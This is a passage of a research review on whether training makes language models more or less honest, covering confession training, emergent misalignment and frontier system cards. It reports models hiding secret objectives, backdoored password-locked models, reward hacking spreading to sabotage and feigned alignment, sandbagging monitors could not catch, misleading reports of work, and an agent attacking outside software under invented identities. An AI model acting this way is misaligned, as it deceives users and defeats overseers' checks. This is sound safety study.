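OpenAI's researchers said that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why. A model's motives are hard to establish without an experiment, such as running the same test with the deployment rule removed. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that such experiments had already shown a model responding to the rule, so confusion did not obviously explain its behaviour. The participant worried that confession training might work well for reward hacking but make other misalignment harder to see. The researchers agreed that this needed study,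 and noted that the score also depends on whether "bad behaviour" includes the motive.

### From small mistakes to secret objectives

A confession reward directly trains the kind of report that developers want. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) instead tested whether training a model to be honest about trivial things would make it honest about serious ones. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two short conversations from each. In one, the assistant answered correctly and confirmed its answer when asked. In the other, it answered incorrectly and then admitted that its answer was false. They trained GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations, including the wrong answers.

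They then gave the model longer tasks, lasting 20 to 150 turns, and instructed it to pursue a second objective and keep it strictly confidential. For example, it had to book trips only with one airline, however expensive, or secretly share a user's location. Before the training, GPT-4.1 never admitted to a secret objective when asked, and it revealed none of the details. Afterward, it almost always admitted to one when it had one, and falsely admitted to one at most 1% of the time. It revealed 28–100% of the details, depending on the task. The model still pursued its secret objectives about as often as before.

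Li and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned to report its beliefs or to report the truth. They chose hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. They trained one version to retract its wrong answers and confirm the right ones, against its own beliefs. That version showed little of the new openness about secret objectives. Another version, trained to confirm the wrong answers it believed and retract the right ones, showed much of that openness, though not all of it. This is good evidence that the model learned something close to honesty, since neither accuracy nor a habit of self-criticism would produce that pattern.

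Disobedience could explain some of the main result, because the model had to break its confidentiality instructions to confess. When developer and user instructions conflicted, the trained model followed the developer's 61% of the time, down from 72% before the training. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause. The secret objective was also written in the prompt, so the model only had to read it to report it, whereas it might not be able to put a goal acquired in training into words.

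### Five kinds of dishonest model

Wang and colleagues tested models with several reasons to lie. Two of their five settings used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released, and the other three used models the researchers had trained or adapted to conceal something.

| Setting | How the model is dishonest |
|---|---|
| Harm Pressure (released model) | It gives wrong multiple-choice answers when the user seems to intend harm |
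| MASK (released model) | It lies when a role gives it a reason to |
| Password Lock | It does worse at mathematics unless the prompt contains a password |
| Secret Side Constraint | It follows an instruction written in code and denies knowing of one |
| Auditing game | It exploits flaws in the systems that score it and denies doing so |

The researchers did not allow training on examples from these settings, because developers most need honest answers to questions they can't check. They trained the models on other confessions instead. In one example, a car-repair assistant instructed to play down dangerous faults admits that it has deceptive goals when a user asks.

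This training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. The combination achieved rates near or above 80% on MASK, Harm Pressure and Secret Side Constraint. Progress was weakest in the auditing game, where the model had to report its own goal. The honesty rate there was 36% with honesty training and 10% with prompting.

Wang and colleagues are unsure how well the model understands its goal, so they don't know what score a fully honest model would get in the auditing game. The low score may therefore not mean that the model was still lying. The model also sometimes admitted its goal without any honesty training. When they asked the untrained model four times, with a prompt for honesty, it gave at least one honest answer about as often as their best method produced one in a single try.

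These models also lied in a fairly narrow range of contexts. When the researchers quoted a model's statements back to it and asked whether they were false, it ranked a lie as more likely to be false than an honest statement 82% of the time on average, and honesty training raised this to 88%. Wang and colleagues take this as some evidence that models don't easily learn to keep up a lie in every context, though they say they made little effort to build a model that would.

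### Whether there was any dishonesty to correct

Marks concluded more generally from these studies that training improves honesty only where the model would otherwise have been dishonest. For example, a model that already says elephants are larger than mice won't become more honest by practising that answer.

Li and colleagues supplied wrong answers as context and trained GPT-4.1 only to admit them. The model then revealed no details of its secret objectives, and on two tasks it admitted to having one much less often than after the full training. It already gave accurate admissions 99% of the time before this training, so there was almost nothing to correct. Adding an instruction to give a false answer, which made the mistakes more like the model's own, partly restored the effect of the full training.

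OpenAI's confession training may have had the same problem. The model it started from, GPT-5 Thinking, already confessed well. The tests tempted it to misbehave, but Marks saw no clear reason for it to lie about this afterwards. He first suspected that the training had only taught the model to write what its judge rewarded. OpenAI's researchers answered that the tests used a different judge, which checked only whether the model admitted the specific bad behaviour. Marks accepted this and suggested that the training had made confessions more thorough rather than more honest.

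The researchers thought he might be right, but didn't rule out that honesty had also improved. The judge used in training had tended to score longer confessions higher, and a longer confession could contain more sentences that a later judge would read as an admission. On some tests, the model falsely confessed slightly more often after training. The researchers also examined failed confessions from before and after the training and found no case in which the model had intentionally left something out. The failures seemed to come from confusion or ambiguity.

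A model that checks its work more carefully may find a fault and report it. This helps its overseer, but a report the model gave before finding the fault could have been just as honest. An OpenAI researcher argued that, for most purposes, trying harder to find the right answer is close to being more honest. The difference still matters for whether honesty is an attractor, because the argument that it isn't concerns models that know something and gain by hiding it.

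Marks wanted to see confession training tested in a setting where the model lies in its confessions before that training. OpenAI's researchers preferred to scale the method up across ordinary tasks, where models may learn to hide their hacks without anyone training them to.

Coding tasks may be a suitable setting for confession training because they produce real concealment for it to correct. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examines 467 episodes in which agents from five models cheated to pass a test that conflicted with the specification. In 97% of them, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning, and in 35% it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. Many of the agents' reports to users disclosed the cheating only partly, using neutral phrases such as "compatibility value" for a special case that broke the specification.

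### A separate channel for honest reports

Confessions might also work because models can behave differently in different output channels. Reasoning models often write "let's hack" in their private reasoning and then don't mention it in the answer. Marks attributes this to the different pressures on the two outputs, since hiding the plan in the reasoning earns no extra reward. If developers never reward dishonesty in a special channel for confessions, a model might be honest there even when its ordinary answers are not.

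Wang and colleagues tried to create such a channel by putting special markers around the honest answers. In some versions they also gave the channel its own writing style, or trained the ordinary assistant to lie when asked the same questions. None of these versions did better than ordinary honesty training. The models still sometimes lied in the honest channel, and training them to be honest there also made the ordinary assistant more honest. Marks remained optimistic about the idea but no longer thought it would be easy. OpenAI's researchers were cautiously optimistic based on their own results.

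A later study had more success by putting honesty in separate weights. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, trained a small set of additional weights that stay off while a model answers and turn on when it reviews the answer. They tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit invented flaws in a scoring system and to deny it. For example, it had learned that the scorer liked answers that mentioned countries' populations. The results were as follows:

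| Reviewer | Flawed answers detected | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, no additional weights | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the additional weights | 96.6% | 95.3% |

Practice at reviewing may explain part of the gap, since ordinary Llama had no training as a reviewer. But it can't easily explain why many of the reviews named the invented flaws, which did not appear in the review training. The additional weights seem to have let the model report what it had learned.

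In the best version, the additional weights also changed how the model processed its earlier answer. When these weights were off until the review began, so the review used the original activations, average accuracy fell from 96% to 85–87%. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once. It is also unclear whether the model had been lying. *Did You Lie?* reports that Llama 3.3 70B is unreliable at introspection, so its denials may have been only a trained habit.

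### Lies that developers trained for their own reasons

Dishonesty that researchers add for an experiment may be easier to remove than dishonesty that comes from ordinary development. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) therefore studied Chinese models that their developers had trained to censor political subjects. The researchers asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave correct ones, which suggests that they knew the facts.

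Training the model to answer honestly about unrelated subjects was among the most reliable ways to get true answers. Showing it examples of truthful answers also worked well, as did replacing the usual chat format with a plain text for it to continue, in which an "unbiased AI" was about to speak. No method removed all the false answers. As in Wang and colleagues' study, the models were good at recognising their own falsehoods when asked to classify an answer.

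These results extend the earlier findings to more realistic lies. They also suggest that the censorship depends heavily on the role the model is playing. But the successful text prompts named an unbiased speaker, so the results don't show that a Qwen model becomes honest when it isn't told how to behave.

### Honesty without a reward for honesty

Wang and colleagues ran a control that comes close to testing whether honesty returns without a reward for it. They suspected that a model trained to lie might lose that behavior during any further training, so they also trained their models on code, ordinary instructions and general web text. Honesty training clearly had a larger effect than any of these. The models therefore recovered mainly because of the honesty examples, although a short round of training on unrelated data is weak evidence of what months of it would do.

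Wang and colleagues also added random noise to the models' activations. If honest answers occupy a wider region than dishonest ones, as Yuan and colleagues proposed, noise should tend to make lying models honest. It generally did not, except in the Password Lock model, whose wrong answers are the least clear cases of lying because the model may have been imitating a weaker one. Reasoning had no significant effect on the honesty of the censored Qwen models either, whereas it did in Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas. Any pull towards honesty in a model's activations seems too weak to undo most lies that developers train in.

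It is also unclear whether honesty spreads further than dishonesty. Li and colleagues trained one model to give the false answers in their dataset, without the admissions that followed. When they asked this model whether its answers were true, it was right 72% of the time, down from 99%. Guessing would give 50%. This training made the model less reliable about its own errors, although no example taught it to deny one. Training on honest admissions had a much larger effect in the secret-objectives experiment, but the two experiments measured different things, so they don't show which habit is easier to teach.

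Bottman and Oblomkov come closest to finding a basin, because two of their models ended up with different levels of honesty under the same reward. On the harder puzzles, with the ratio set at 0.92, honesty fell to 4–15% in a model trained under this reward from the start. They trained another copy first with a reward given only for verdicts it could back up, then switched it to the same reward as the first model. That copy stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs.

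Most of this difference comes from skill. The earlier training had raised the model's success rate from 66% to 77%, which raises the ratio from 0.92 to about 1.07, so honesty now earned more reward than bluffing. In another case, a model stayed 83% honest even though its ratio was 0.93 when the reward changed. Honesty may have persisted against the reward there, but the model could still improve after the change, and a small gain in skill would have made honesty earn more than bluffing again.

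## Experiments in which training makes models less honest

Bottman and Oblomkov's models became dishonest when bluffing earned more reward. Other models have become less honest, and worse in many other ways, after training that never rewarded lying.

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on programming examples in which the assistant's code had security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, but also began to give toxic and harmful answers to ordinary questions. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment". Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational, so the flaws can't be the whole cause. The effect also seems to depend on what the flaws suggest about the assistant that wrote them. *Model Organisms for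 Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before the result was published had not expected it.

### How much of the damage is dishonesty

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with GPT-4o. For each of several subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, and the subtly wrong answers made it slightly more so. After training on bad car advice, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

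Such advice is malicious, but it isn't a lie. The test used 44 prompts and scored answers for malicious intent and for encouraging illegal or unethical acts, so a model could fail it while still saying what it believed.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, measured dishonesty more directly, using parts of the MASK benchmark. Because MASK compares answers with the model's own beliefs, a model that has simply absorbed false medical claims doesn't lose points for repeating them. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used the same benchmark on a larger model. The table shows honesty scores, where higher is better:

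| Model | Harmful training data | What the questions involve | Without the harmful data | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong mathematics | Facts supplied in the prompt | 56.9 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong medical advice | Facts supplied in the prompt | 55.1 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | Requests for disinformation | 71.2 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Risky financial advice | MASK | 56.3 | 46.2 |

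These large drops did not appear in every test. Training on wrong mathematics did not lower the small model's honesty on the disinformation questions. On a second benchmark, which compares a model's written reasoning with its final answer, the deception rate was 27% for the original model, 22% after training on correct medical advice, and 34% after training on severely wrong medical advice. Training on severely insecure code left the rate at 27%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports higher rates of dishonesty and deception in all four models trained on similar data.

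A small amount of bad data can make a model less honest. When Hu and colleagues mixed 1% of wrong medical advice into an ordinary instruction dataset, Qwen2.5 7B's honesty score fell by a quarter compared with the original model. Llama's fell by only 8%, and its deception rate showed no clear trend as the share of bad data rose. The rate was 26% with no bad data, 21% with 5%, 31% with 30% and 27% with 50%. Shares of 5% to 20% left both models' scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge about the same, so developers who watched only those scores would have missed the change in honesty.

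Most of these lies concern the outside world, such as whether a product is safe. The best evidence on models' reports about themselves comes from *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, in which three sizes of GPT-4.1 were trained on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. After training, the models' answers averaged 0.71 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for the original models tested. The trained models rated their own harmfulness at 0.62, whereas a strategic liar would have denied being harmful.

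### Why a narrow fault becomes a broad one

A model trained on bad medical advice can fit its data in at least two ways. It can learn to give bad advice about medicine and behave normally otherwise, or to give bad advice in general. Both rules fit the training data because the data contain only medical questions.

In a later paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Turner, Soligo and their co-authors asked why models tend to learn the general rule. They could make a model learn the narrow one, but to do so they added a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. They then compared the two solutions by two measures:

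- Efficiency: how well a solution fits the training data for a given amount of change to the weights.
- Stability: how well that fit survives when someone disturbs the changed weights.

The general rule needed less change to the model and tolerated disturbance better. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it should favour a solution that needs less change, and a solution that tolerates disturbance is easier to stay in.

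The change to a model can also be very small. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues misaligned models by adding a rank-1 adapter to a single weight matrix. For a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns, such an adapter has only *m* + *n* numbers. Methods of this kind could make a model with 14 billion parameters give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time.

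A small change can affect much of a model's behaviour if it strengthens a character the model already contains. OpenAI's researchers looked for such a character with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into separate features. One feature responded most strongly to text quoting morally questionable people. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. The researchers suggest that training on bad advice strengthens the characters most likely to give it, and that the misbehaviour spreads because those characters also do other bad things.

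They found further support in an experiment with reinforcement learning, which gives a model only a score for each answer and no example to copy. When graders rewarded wrong answers, the reasoning model o3-mini also became broadly misaligned and sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. Because a score carries very little information, the researchers infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify".

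These results weaken the argument from the simplicity prior. If a selective liar needs an extra rule for when to lie, then a model that behaves badly only on medical questions needs an extra rule for when to behave badly, and dropping that rule makes the policy shorter. A learner that avoids exceptions should therefore become consistently good if its training data are good, and consistently bad if enough of them are bad. If honesty is an attractor, a broadly harmful and dishonest character may be one too.

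The same tendency can make models more honest. After Li, Phuong and Tan trained GPT-4.1 to admit trivial errors, it also admitted to secret objectives. In both cases, the model seems to have generalised from a few acts to the kind of assistant that would perform them.

Two findings count against the idea that misalignment is a second strong attractor. First, a model that gives misaligned answers 40% of the time still answers normally in most cases, which looks more like a change in how often it adopts each character than a stable switch to a new one. Second, models can learn the narrow task before they become misaligned. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models trained on insecure code were misaligned by step 40, but stopping at step 8 preserved their performance on the task without the misalignment.

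### Whether a misaligned model comes back

Training the misaligned GPT-4o on a small number of secure code examples almost completely removed the misalignment that 6,000 examples of insecure code had produced. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues give the number of secure examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another. The comparison with 6,000 doesn't show that good behaviour is easier to restore than to remove, because 6,000 was the size of the dataset and fewer insecure examples might have been enough to misalign the model.

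Secure code is also the direct opposite of the insecure code that had caused the misalignment. Correct health advice was a better test of whether the model would recover, because it has nothing to do with code. After training on about 140 examples of it, only 0.5% of the model's answers were misaligned. This training still encouraged the recovery, however, because correct, helpful answers are what a good assistant would write. They may strengthen the good character just as bad advice strengthens the bad one.

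Other details suggest the recovery was incomplete. A model retrained on health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds had not returned to their original levels after 180 training steps.

Training on harmless data can also make a model worse. OpenAI's researchers tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, including unprompted suggestions of suicide to users with everyday problems. Fine-tuning it on harmless human-written text raised that rate, in some cases tripling it. If good behaviour attracted models from any nearby starting point, this slightly misaligned model should have improved.

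Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that a model's rapid recovery from misalignment depended largely on the length of the answers it was trained on. They trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice, as one would expect if it had returned to an attractor. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the recovered model could become misaligned again.

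They also noticed that safe advice required smaller updates to the weights than risky advice, as if the model resisted becoming misaligned. The difference in length might explain this too, since it affects how the training error is averaged. *An Emergent Mirage* cites work by Ji and colleagues, who argue that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards the behaviour they learned from their original training text. That text contains both honest and dishonest people, so this tendency would not be a pull towards honesty.

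After corrective training, models' self-reports can improve more than their behaviour. When the GPT-4.1 models in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* were trained on correct answers to the same 800 trivia questions, their ratings of their own harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14, but the measured harmfulness of their answers fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The largest model's answers recovered well (from 0.80 to 0.18), but the two smaller models still gave harmful answers while describing themselves as mostly harmless. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers scored only the worst of ten answers to each question. Still, an overseer who relied on the smaller models' self-reports would have overestimated the repair. The models may have sincerely believed their self-reports, since corrective training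 could change how a model describes itself without fully changing how it behaves.

Retraining might also remove misbehaviour only in the situations that developers test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment without removing it, so that it appears only in particular contexts.

Researchers extracted a direction for honesty from the 70-billion-parameter Llama before its training on risky financial advice, then added it to the trained model's activations. The MASK score rose from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%, above the original model's 56.3%, while the share of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. The harmful training therefore seems to have left the honesty direction usable. *Did You Lie?* found a weaker signal in models trained specifically to lie, so honesty may be easier to restore in a model that became dishonest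 as a side effect. The intervention doesn't change the model's weights, so the improvement depends on continuing to add the direction.

### When training rewards cheating

Training a model on bad advice is an artificial way to damage it. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, is more realistic. For example, a model might change the tests that its code must pass.

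OpenAI's researchers compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family that practised the same programming tasks. One had a weak grader that didn't notice changes to the tests, and by the end of training it cheated about 80% of the time. The other had a stricter grader and almost never cheated. Neither gave any misaligned answers on the 44 prompts. The researchers therefore used three other tests:

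- Tool deception: whether the model confidently answers a question that requires a tool it doesn't have.
- Oversight sabotage: whether it removes safety checks that get in the way of its objective.
- Impossible facts: whether it makes up details of events after its training data ends.

The cheating model did worse on the first two tests but not the third. A GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of cheating did worse on all three. The first test is the closest to self-report, because a confident answer falsely implies that the model could look something up.

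The honest programmer's results are more encouraging. Its tool deception declined during training, although nobody was training it to be honest about its tools. Tool deception rose in the cheating copy. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary training can improve honesty, but only if the grader is good. It doesn't fully test whether a model returns to honesty, because the researchers had not first made this one dishonest. The model may also have learned from the strict grader, as a general lesson, that false claims of success aren't rewarded.

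*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, studied reward hacking in the kind of programming environments Anthropic uses to train its own models. Anthropic first gave a model information about ways to cheat. Once the model began cheating, it also began to sabotage work and to be dishonest about itself by pretending to share its developers' goals. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations then made it behave well in similar conversations, but misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent. If honesty were a single attractor, restoring it in conversation should also have restored it in the model's work as an agent.

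Later studies agree on when misalignment rises but less on by how much. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), it rose clearly when models started to hack, but not in runs where they never learned to. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK's AI Security Institute, found some misalignment from reward hacking outside Anthropic's production environments. A reader of their post pointed out that the rates were low on every test except one.

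Cheating may not spread into other misbehaviour if the model sees it as permitted. With inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained this way cheated but were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. Betley and colleagues similarly found that training on insecure code did no broader damage when the code was presented as educational. The *Shallow Beliefs* result also suggests that developers could protect a model's honesty without eliminating every flaw in their scoring.

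Convincing the model in advance does not seem to work as well. *Shallow Beliefs* also tested models that had read synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. These models expressed that view when questioned and defended it in debate, but still became misaligned when they learned to hack. A model's sincerely stated belief may therefore have little effect on how later training changes the model. The prompts are not fully reliable either. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, a prompt that asked the model to hack produced the highest average rate of misalignment, although the differences were uncertain.

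### When training rewards approval

Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. In 2024, Wen and colleagues showed that RLHF can make models better at convincing raters that wrong answers are right without making them better at the task. Researchers have since studied how RLHF affects the model's own beliefs.

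Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied shopping assistants built on small Llama models. A user asks for a product with a certain feature but can see only its price. The assistant either knows that the product has the feature, knows that it doesn't, or has no information about it. RLHF trained the assistant for immediate user satisfaction, which rewards good news whether or not it is true. The table shows how often an assistant built on Llama 3 8B claimed that the feature was there:

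| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If half of the products have the feature, these figures mean that a "yes" based on known facts was right 88% of the time before the training and 59% afterwards. Meanwhile, more than 80% of the assistant's responses earned the top rating.

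The assistant did not seem to have become confused about the facts. Liang and colleagues estimated its belief separately, from the probability it gave each option in a multiple-choice question. They then calculated an index of indifference to truth:

index = 1 − |*r*|

The index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between how likely the assistant thinks a statement is to be true and whether it claims the statement is true. An honest assistant has an *r* near 1, and one that always asserts the opposite of its belief has an *r* near −1, so both score close to 0. An assistant whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs scores close to 1. RLHF raised the index by 0.285.

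Training therefore moved the assistant towards ignoring its beliefs rather than asserting the opposite. This resembles the human simulator, which needs no hidden goal or plan to deceive anyone. The result complicates the claim that honesty is an attractor because it is simple, since telling users what they want to hear is also a simple policy, and here the reward favoured it over honesty.

On the shopping tasks, RLHF also increased paltering, the use of true statements to give a false impression, by 57.8%, and the harm that paltering did to users' decisions nearly doubled. Paltering is honest in the strict sense, so training that penalised only false statements would not penalise it.

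Asking models to reason first consistently increased paltering and empty rhetoric on a wider set of advisory tasks, for example by 11.5% and 20.9% in GPT-4o mini. Yuan and colleagues, however, found that reasoning made models more likely to recommend honesty in moral dilemmas. Reasoning can evidently improve a model's advice about honesty while also making its sales pitches more misleading.

All of these claims are about products and other facts outside the model. But the false claims were rewarded when evaluators wanted good news and couldn't check it, and the same is often true when models report on themselves. The evaluators don't all have to be biased. In simulations by Hu and colleagues, training a model on its conversations with users significantly reduced its honesty even when only 10% of the users were biased.

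Rewarding correct answers instead of approval removes the incentive to flatter but leaves an incentive to guess. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning slightly improved accuracy but led to many more made-up answers. The authors propose a score with three parts: a reward *w*₁ for a correct answer, a reward *w*₂ for admitting uncertainty, and a penalty *w*₃ for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns more on average than admitting uncertainty when:

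*p* > (*w*₂ + *w*₃) / (*w*₁ + *w*₃)

If developers reward only accuracy, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are both zero, and the model should guess however unsure it is. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one, and admitting uncertainty scores zero, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure.

Friedl and colleagues' definition counts a system's best guess as honest even if the system assigns it a probability of only 20%. Presenting the guess as knowledge is dishonest. The penalty can discourage this on questions with known answers, but developers can't apply it to self-reports when they can't tell whether those reports are wrong.

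## Honesty in released frontier models

A company training a model for release rewards many things, including honest reports, finished tasks and satisfied users. The released model's behaviour shows the combined effect of these rewards, but not how much each one contributed.

Most of the evidence comes from system cards, documents that developers publish with new models to describe their testing. The developers choose most of these tests, run them and grade the answers, often with their other models. Outside organisations also test some models before release, sometimes for only a few days.

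### Whether newer models are more honest

In the older models that Ren and colleagues tested on MASK, honesty fell as training compute grew. Anthropic's recent models don't show that pattern. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview correctly answered 60% of a set of hard factual questions, up from about 41% for the best earlier Claude model, and that its honesty on MASK equalled the previous best, 95.4%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, puts that model's MASK score slightly below those of Mythos Preview and the less capable Sonnet 5, but above those of the other models compared. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to measure further improvement on MASK.

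Anthropic also has an AI investigator probe each model in about 3,200 simulated sessions, which another model then scores. Only a few of the measures concern self-report. Opus 5 improved a great deal on one of these, which tracks whether a model discloses its own bad or lazy work. Another compares what a model says about itself, especially about ethical decisions, with what it does, and Opus 5 was more consistent than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5.

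OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra, for example by claiming to have checked something it hadn't. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't available, Sol failed to mention that about ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions against deception that its products normally include.

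Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found an even larger drop. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or didn't correct them.

Astra gave no false labels in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. At the earlier rate, it would have given about 34. This suggests that its earlier lies depended on what they would achieve, as the goal-directed argument predicts, though the explanation may also have just made accuracy seem more important.

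Progress from one model to the next isn't always steady. AISI gave Claude models a transcript in which they appeared to have already begun undermining AI safety research, and let them carry on from there. This resembles testing whether a model returns to honesty within a single answer. AISI also counted how often a model's reasoning and output disagreed:

| Model | Actively continued the misconduct | Reasoning and output disagreed |
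|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Mythos Preview | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 13.6% | 15.6% |
| Opus 5 | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Mythos 5 had the worst results here and Opus 5 had the best, although the two have similar capabilities on many tests. Anthropic had found Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, so Mythos 5's weakness appeared only in some tests. Sonnet 5's ranking also depends on the measure. It did better than Opus 5 on MASK, but Anthropic judged it less aligned overall than the more capable Opus and Mythos models.

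These comparisons don't support the idea that honesty declines steadily with capability. But the models also differ in training, and Soares would say they may still be too weak for his argument to apply.

### The dishonesty that remains

Opus 5 writes private reasoning before it answers, which makes some of its dishonesty easy to see. Anthropic used other models to summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the end of Opus 5's training, and found a surprising number in which it confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. On one cube-folding puzzle, it guessed "B" because that was the typical answer to such puzzles, then told the user that only B kept the diagonals consistent.

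"B" was an honest answer by Friedl and colleagues' definition, because it was the model's best guess. The model's account of how it had reached that answer was dishonest. More rarely, the answer itself differed from the model's conclusion. When Opus 5 had to estimate how likely some code was to compile, it settled on 0.85 several times in its reasoning and then answered 0.82.

In another case, Opus 5 was given a multiple-choice question about a company's finances. It calculated 3,300, which wasn't one of the options, so it tried to guess the answer key. It chose 3,600, decided to leave out a figure that would have exposed the mismatch, and presented 3,600 as the result of its calculation. This is close to what a human simulator does. Anthropic saw misleading accounts at least this serious in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, which could still mean dozens in every million.

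On a test of factual knowledge, Opus 5 gave more correct answers than Opus 4.8 but also more wrong ones, because it attempted more questions. The wrong answers may have been sincere, but training that rewarded accuracy and penalized mistakes too lightly would also produce this pattern.

Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's activations into short descriptions, to look for dishonesty that the written reasoning doesn't reveal. In one expense audit, the model noticed that it was about to count a receipt twice and wrote in its reasoning that it would note the overlap. The tool's descriptions included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the inflated total without mentioning the overlap.

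In other transcripts, the model made up facts while the tool described them as fabrications. If those descriptions are accurate, the model was lying rather than making mistakes. Anthropic mostly examined an early version of Opus 5, and only transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so these cases don't show how common such lies are.

Models can also be fairly honest with their users while deceiving other people. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity problems in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes tried to slip malicious code into open-source software outside the exercise. In some cases it invented identities to deceive the software's developers, or made useful contributions first to win their trust.

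Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. Deception helped with a hard task, and training on honest reports to users might not cover this form of it. Soares expects this kind of failure, although a simple rule could still prevent most of it, as the clearer instructions did here.

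### Lies that nobody detects

The number of detected lies can fall because a model lies less or because its lies are harder to detect. OpenAI's largest comparison of Astra and Sol does not distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past use of Codex, its coding agent, and had each model redo the last step with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. It flagged less serious misconduct, such as overstated confidence, in 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol.

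The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor caught every case of serious misconduct by Sol but only 47% of those by Astra, the flags would be consistent with equal serious misconduct by both models. The same would be true of less serious misconduct if the monitor caught all of Sol's cases and 70% of Astra's.

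Detection probably didn't fall that far for the most destructive actions, which OpenAI thinks a monitor can recognise without seeing any reasoning. Subtler misconduct is harder to recognise, because a false claim of success can look like an honest mistake. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, the model could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch this. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

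AI judges can miss lies too. Mythos 5 scored the simulated sessions with Opus 5, and any lie it missed wouldn't have affected the score. Both are Claude models, and *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues, about an earlier model, that evaluators from the same family may agree because they share assumptions.

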